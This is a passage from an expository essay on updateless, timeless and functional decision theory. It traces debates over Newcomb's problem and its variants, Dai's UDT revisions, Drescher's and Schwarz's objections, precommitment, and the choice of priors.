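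Drescher called this very elegant, but he thought it worked because of how Dai had set up the program. Dai's program calls the same S twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Drescher wrote another version in which the prediction comes from S1, a fixed piece of code that in fact gives the same answers as S. Changing the output of S then does not change the prediction, so S should take both boxes whatever S1 does. If S1 one-boxes, box B is full nine times in ten, and two-boxing gains S an extra $900 on average. If S1 two-boxes, box B is full one time in ten, and the average gain is $100.

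The two programs describe the same physical events and give the same payout for whatever S actually returns. They differ only on what would have happened if S had returned something else, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. Drescher agreed that Dai's program was the right one, but objected that UDT didn't explain why, so whoever wrote the program might be assuming the answer the theory was supposed to provide. He had the same worry about which facts to treat as inputs to S and which to build into the program or leave as background knowledge.

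Dai replied that S stands for the actual code of UDT and is not a variable that the programmer can place wherever convenient. A real AI would care about all possible world programs, and would work out which one it was in by checking which programs call it with its current memories and observations. In a story about Omega, those inputs would include Omega's explanation of the rules and enough evidence to trust it.

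That explains how an agent could learn the rules of the game, but Drescher's two programs can call S with the same inputs. Dai's original post contains a better answer. If S1 always returns what S returns, then choosing an output for S also settles the output of S1, so an agent that recognised this would one-box even in Drescher's program. But the agent would have to recognise it through its mathematical intuition, which Dai had left as a black box. The agent would have to judge what S1 would return if S returned something it doesn't in fact return, and Drescher was asking for the principle behind such judgments.

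Another commenter thought that the world program was part of the problem's description and that Dai had simply translated it. If two translations aren't mathematically equivalent, the description must be incomplete. This happened elsewhere in the thread, when Dai and a commenter wrote different programs for a game in which you choose red or green after hearing that a simulation of you chose wrongly and was shot. They had understood Omega's procedure differently. In Dai's version, one color was correct from the start, while in the other, whichever color the simulation chose became the wrong answer.

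Drescher denied that his example was like this. He said that the physical description was complete, and that the main job of a decision theory is to work out the consequences of acts you don't take. The commenter answered that in Drescher's program Omega never really asks you for a decision. If S has to equal S1, the program has already fixed your choice, and if S can differ from S1, Omega is simulating somebody else. This is a good reason to prefer Dai's program if you already think of yourself as choosing for every copy of your code. A causal decision theorist doesn't, and would say that the simulation and the person in front of the boxes are separate, and that only one of them is still open to choice.

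AlephNeil's treatment of the smoking lesion, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, drew a similar complaint. AlephNeil argued that UDT recommends smoking because it treats the agent as writing its own code from scratch. On that assumption, no lesion could have partly determined the code beforehand, so the correlation between smoking and cancer doesn't affect the decision. One reader who otherwise praised the summary said that reframing the problem to get the correct answer seemed like cheating.

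### Choosing the whole policy

Yudkowsky had praised Dai's theory for deciding on the spot, one input at a time. In February 2010, Dai described a fault in this approach in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had assumed that if the algorithm chose the best output for each input it received, it would follow the best overall strategy.

In Dai's counterexample, Omega tells you that it has copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy has to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. An agent using the original theory, which he now called UDT1, considers what follows from returning A on the input "1". But it has no obvious way to tell what this implies about the output for "2", since the other copy runs the same code on a different input. If it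 assumes that both copies will choose alike, it expects to get nothing from either option.

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, chooses a policy first and looks at the input afterwards. In McAllister's notation, it finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns whatever f prescribes for the input it has received. Here it might choose "A if 1, B if 2". The reverse policy is just as good, but both copies run the same code, so they settle on the same one.

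The transparent boxes create a similar problem under rule B. With a 1% error rate, a policy of always two-boxing earns $11,000 on average. Suppose a UDT1 agent sees one box state, full or empty, and expects that it would two-box on the other. One-boxing only on a full box would lower its average to $10,990, and one-boxing only on an empty box would lower it to $10,010, so the agent two-boxes in either case. One-boxing in both cases would raise the average to $990,000. UDT1.1 finds this policy because it compares all four policies instead of choosing each action separately.

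Not everyone accepted that the revision was necessary. One commenter pointed out that a UDT1 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would get Dai's example right, because the intuition could imply that the other copy will choose the opposite option. Another called this cheating, since it meant picking the strategies first and then assuming an intuition that fits them. The formalism does allow such an intuition, but one that reliably picked out the best combination of answers would already be making the selection that UDT1.1 makes explicit.

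### Learning the prediction by calculation

UDT1.1 chooses a policy before using its input, but it can't ignore what it works out while choosing. Dai had noticed this problem in 2009, when he imagined two similar agents playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in turn, with the second seeing the first one's move. If the second player doesn't update on what it sees, it can still treat the two moves as linked, and cooperate. But if it has enough computing power to simulate the first player exactly, it can calculate that player's move. It is then no longer uncertain about the move, so its own choice no longer seems to affect it, and it defects. The first player expects this and defects as well.

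A commenter asked why the second player would bring about mutual defection by running the simulation. Dai answered that in his theory the player had no choice. The mathematical intuition determines which calculations the agent does, and the theory optimises the agent's output but not how the intuition reaches its conclusions. A less thorough intuition might lead to a better result here, though in rock-paper-scissors you would want to simulate your opponent if you could. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

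Drescher turned the difficulty into a version of Newcomb's problem known as "agent simulates predictor". Box B is closed, and the roles are partly reversed:

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail. It reasons from what it knows about the agent's decision theory and computing power.
2. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it calculates whether box B is full.
3. Having proved what the prediction is, the agent gives it a probability of 1 whichever act it considers. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better.
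4. The predictor can foresee all this without a simulation. It leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent has in effect made the closed box transparent by deducing what is inside. If it had seen the contents, UDT would have required it to disregard them when choosing a policy. But the deduced contents are not part of its input, and it does worse than an agent with too little computing power to deduce them.

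LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a statement of the problem by Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, and a later post by Chris Leong on whether the problem is "fair". One commenter compared the predictor to a rock, because nothing the agent decides affects it. The predictor looks that way to the agent once the agent has finished the simulation, but it is still right about the agent because it understood how the agent would reason.

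Some of this work took place on a private mailing list, the "decision theory workshop", and Dai later reposted some of his messages publicly so that he could refer to them. In one, he replied to Nesov, who wanted to treat the predictor as responding to the agent's strategy rather than to its source code. Dai doubted that this was possible in general and offered two more problems. In the first, Omega simulates you for 10^100 steps of computation and predicts one-boxing only if you reach that decision within the limit, but you have 10^200 steps. UDT1 seems to spend too long thinking. In the second, Omega puts $1 million in every one of a million boxes except the one it predicts you will choose, so you want to be hard to predict. In both problems, how you reach the decision matters at least as much as what you decide.

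In another message, Dai proposed a theory called UDT2, in which the agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. His example is again a prisoner's dilemma, between agent A, which has 10^100 steps, and agent B, which has vastly more. A could turn itself into a program that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into that same program in time. B might still simulate A and learn what it has done, but B would also learn that A will defect unless B makes the same change. Dai thought UDT2 would also solve Drescher's problem and his own two variants. But he had not worked out how to state the theory precisely, and when he reposted the message he said he wasn't very happy with the idea.

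## The case for taking both boxes, and later doubts about updatelessness

Timeless and updateless decision theory both explain how an agent could come to leave the $1,000 behind. A two-boxer thinks leaving it is a mistake, given that you care only about money and the predictor will never test you again. You can see a million dollars in box B. The predictor has gone, and nothing you do now will remove the money. You know exactly what each act will bring you, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The same is true if box B is empty.

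A one-boxer who has already seen inside the box can't argue that the choice is evidence about its contents. Two-boxers can also use the transparent case to argue for taking both boxes when the box is closed. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Preston Greene (2018) discusses Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's principle that if you can tell you would prefer the same option whatever full information revealed, you should choose it now. Under this principle, someone who would take both boxes whether they saw that the box was full or empty should also take both when it is closed. EDT violates the principle because it recommends one-boxing only when the box is closed. But the principle doesn't favor two-boxing by itself, since someone who would take one box whatever they saw can follow it too.

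### Functional decision theory and Schwarz's objection

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a successor to TDT and UDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote up for academic philosophers. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. When it sees that the box is full, it takes only that box, for much the same reason as a TDT agent.

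The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. He later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he complains that you can see the million in the box, but FDT treats this as irrelevant. He calls the theory's advice insane, and thinks a blackmail case shows this most clearly. Someone has learned a secret that would ruin you, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers mostly leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz answers that this blackmailer has already come to you, and you can't now choose not to have been blackmailed.

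He agrees that it is beneficial to be disposed to one-box. In reply to a reader, he wrote that people facing the boxes would be better off if they had always been irrational, since the predictor would then very likely have put in the million. But he denies that this makes one-boxing rational. A disposition can be worth having because of how other people respond to it, even if acting on it later leaves you worse off.

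Schwarz also points out that you can get some of these useful dispositions without changing your decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay, so CDT would recommend refusing. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. That agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This reasonably answers the worry that evolution or a good engineer would reject CDT, but it doesn't help someone who faces the boxes and wants only money.

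His other main objection is that an FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical falsehood is true. The function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, and the agent has to imagine a different output. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no full account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box here, which is an ordinary possibility.

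The difficulty over impossible suppositions is a serious obstacle to turning FDT into a working procedure, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is right. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case about two-boxing from neutral premises.

### Does it matter who ends up richer?

One-boxers can point to their winnings, but a common reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the money proves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that somebody could design a problem to favor a bad theory. For example, "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, would do very well if a predictor paid exactly those who followed it. But Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of what you will do, regardless of how you decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

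Greene agrees that the predictor isn't rewarding irrationality as such. He thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

Schwarz thinks that which agents do better depends on how you measure success. If two people both see a full box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than the other, and the same is true if they both see an empty one. FDT agents do better only if you also count how often each kind of agent finds a full box. He thinks it makes sense to count this when deciding what kind of agent to build, but he would judge a decision theory by its results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He says he can't prove his test is the better one.

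Greene explains the disagreement by comparing it to an experiment. A researcher testing a drug varies the treatment and controls for everything the treatment doesn't affect. If you vary the act, you hold the contents of the box fixed, and two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If you vary the agent's decision theory, the contents can change, because the theory affects the prediction. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects correctly.

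Greene prefers the second experiment for judging rationality. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep you from your goals, and he finds it odd to count your rationality as another obstacle. That is a good reason to care about the second experiment, but a two-boxer can agree that this is odd and still ask what taking one box achieves *now*.

The second experiment also supports FDT less than it appears to. It starts when the agent can first adopt a decision theory, so it doesn't cover cases where the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. In those cases, the agent's theory can't have affected what is in the box. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality as a decision maker. FDT still recommends one-boxing there, so its defenders need a further argument.

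Schwarz describes a case where the same gap leads to a worse result. You are deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. Under Greene's experiment, declining would come out ahead, because the theory you adopt has no effect on what your father did.

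### Binding yourself beforehand

A CDT agent could perhaps get the million without giving up CDT, by committing itself to one-box before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the prediction, because the commitment would make the million much more likely. The same agent would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because not smoking wouldn't prevent cancer.

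Suppose you deposit $2,000 and lose it if you take both boxes. In front of a full box, two-boxing now leaves you with $999,000 and one-boxing with $1,000,000. CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing because it pays more. The deposit changes the later choice, so it doesn't show that you should leave the $1,000 behind when you have made no deposit.

The deadline for making the deposit depends on the agent's decision theory. A CDT agent has to make it before the prediction, because afterwards the deposit would only stop the agent from collecting an extra $1,000. An EDT agent can still want to make it after the prediction if it hasn't looked in the box and thinks the predictor would have foreseen the deposit, because committing would then be good news about what is in the box. Once the agent has looked, committing gives no further evidence about the contents, so EDT also recommends against the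 deposit.

In the usual story, you first hear about the prediction when somebody offers you the boxes. This is a problem for the philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", an agent that makes a plan when the plan looks best and sticks to it later. Greene points out that without a warning, the agent has no plan to stick to, so it takes both boxes.

Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" avoids the need for a warning. It recommends the acts you *would have* bound yourself to before you had any evidence, judged by your initial beliefs. This is close to UDT, but Greene raises a problem. Suppose the prediction was made at noon on July 1, 2017. If you judge strategies by their causal effects, binding yourself to one-box is worth about $1,000,000 before noon and costs you $1,000 after it. You should therefore do it only if you think the probability that it is still before noon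 is more than about one in a thousand. But it is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should give to being at a particular time. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this, because it evaluates the output of a function instead of relying on causes and times. FDT would then also need an answer to Schwarz's objection about impossible suppositions.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* offers a two-boxer's explanation of why binding is attractive. It distinguishes "0-you", before you see the contents, from "1-you", afterwards. DiGiovanni argues that 1-you makes no mistake in taking both boxes, and that if there is anything to regret, it is that 0-you couldn't bind 1-you. A one-boxer might answer that 1-you is choosing a policy, and that one-boxing is the most profitable one. DiGiovanni replies that this is true only by the standards of someone who is uncertain what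 the boxes contain, and 1-you has already seen the contents. Using the earlier probabilities anyway assumes that updatelessness is right.

This limited point seems correct. The calculations behind UDT show which policy is best before you look, but not that you should still judge by that standard afterwards. DiGiovanni accepts that it may be reasonable for 0-you to convince yourself of updatelessness, just as it may be reasonable to make the deposit.

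### Seeing a full box when the predictor is perfect

DiGiovanni's argument assumes that you are really in front of a full box, which is awkward if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor fills the box only for people who would one-box on seeing it full, then nobody who would two-box ever sees a full box. It is then unclear what the predictor found out about the two-boxers, since they never face the choice it had to predict.

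In the 2019 post *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Chris Leong argued that the problem, read literally, leaves you nothing to decide, because if you see the million, you are going to take one box. To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, you have to relax some part of the story. Leong had previously proposed erasing your knowledge that the box is full, but came to think it better to relax the assumption that you are really there. Either you really see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one. A two-boxer then fits the story, because the simulated two-boxer sees a full box and takes both, and the real one finds box B empty.

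Leong says we count this as the same problem by social convention. It is also unclear what simulating a situation that can't occur means, so Leong suggests giving the agent an *input* that represents the situation and seeing how it responds.

One commenter saw no difficulty and wrote a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Such a program can work like Dai's world programs. The predictor looks up the agent's answer to the input "full", and if the answer is "both", the real agent receives the input "empty". Leong replied that the program still needed a justification, because in the usual wording *you* see a full box, rather than either you or a simulation of you. The commenter then agreed that Leong was justifying an approach people already used.

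This difference affects the argument for two-boxing. If "the box is full" is an input, it may be false, and a good response to it is one that works well wherever the function runs. If it instead describes a real situation, the money is there and you can take all of it. The LessWrong user dxu used the first reading to object to Schwarz's blackmail case, arguing that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of you, and that your decision whether to pay determines whether you are the real one. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

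If you aren't sure whether you are real or in the predictor's simulation, even CDT can recommend one-boxing. If you are in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in front of the real you. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. So if you care about the real person's winnings, a chance of roughly one in a thousand that you are in the simulation is enough to justify one-boxing. But this works only if the simulation is detailed enough for you to mistake it for your own life. Leong doubts that it needs that much detail, since a predictor may need to copy only the parts of your mind that affect the decision.

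The puzzle about perfection also disappears if the predictor sometimes errs. One reader objected that Schwarz's examples of CDT agents doing better were logically impossible, and Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. With a 1% error rate, one two-boxer in a hundred finds a full box, and the argument for taking both boxes applies fully to that person.

### Which prior, and how far back?

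Someone who wants to choose by the probabilities held before looking still has to say which probabilities to use. In a story about boxes, the author supplies these. Commenting on a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, said that FDT should do well by the prior for the problem in question, meaning the probabilities held before some observation. MacAskill objected with an example in which your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that it would be silly to order avocado because it does best by your prior.

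A policy can handle this, because "order whichever tasted better" is also best by the prior. Real agents pose a harder problem, because no thought experiment specifies their priors. Demski argues in the 2024 post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and that such a prior includes some very strange worlds. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You now know that you live on Earth. UDT still counts the lizards' reward at its original probability, so it recommends refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging if the reward is large enough. By the same reasoning, it would recommend taking both boxes, so it recommends one-boxing only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the million.

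Demski also asks how long you should keep caring about a possibility that you know didn't happen. In a repeated version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for another $100 every week because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, you would have received $10,000 in every week for which Omega predicted you would pay. UDT recommends paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that never happened.

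One possible compromise, which Demski calls "eventual learning", is to judge policies by a prior that is updated on your observations only after a delay. You would pay Omega for a while and then stop. With a long enough delay, you would also leave the $1,000 when you saw a full box, because the prior wouldn't yet include what you had just seen. Demski doesn't claim that this is the right rule, and the rule doesn't specify how long the delay should be. With no delay, it amounts to ordinary updating.

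In the post, an imaginary opponent makes Nesov's point that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski replies that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent with a bad enough prior probably wouldn't. Results about when agents keep their own properties over time are called "tiling" results, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic ones for several versions of UDT. A proof that an agent would keep its decision theory under certain conditions still wouldn't show that it had started with a good prior.

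### Outcomes you have already ruled out

Even with an agreed prior, a person who wasn't born updateless needs a reason to become updateless. The 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* looks for reasons that don't assume the conclusion. Its author is sympathetic to UDT but grants that acting on it means, roughly, doing something you currently judge to be bad.

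The stakes are higher in a case called Bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a version in which you are the last person left in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you and no more predictors to meet. You have to take one of two transparent boxes, and you can see a live bomb in the left one. The right one is safe but costs a small fee. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose the right box on seeing it, and Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box.

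That policy is excellent when judged beforehand. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they save the fee at a negligible risk of death. But if you see the bomb and are about to take the left box anyway, you are in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor was wrong. The same reasoning tells you to leave $1,000 beside an empty box B when Omega tests your response to both a full box and an empty one. In each case you accept a loss from an error you can already see, because a policy of accepting it was best in advance. Following this principle in Bomb means dying to save a small fee, whereas a one-boxer who sees a full box gives up $1,000 and still leaves with a million.
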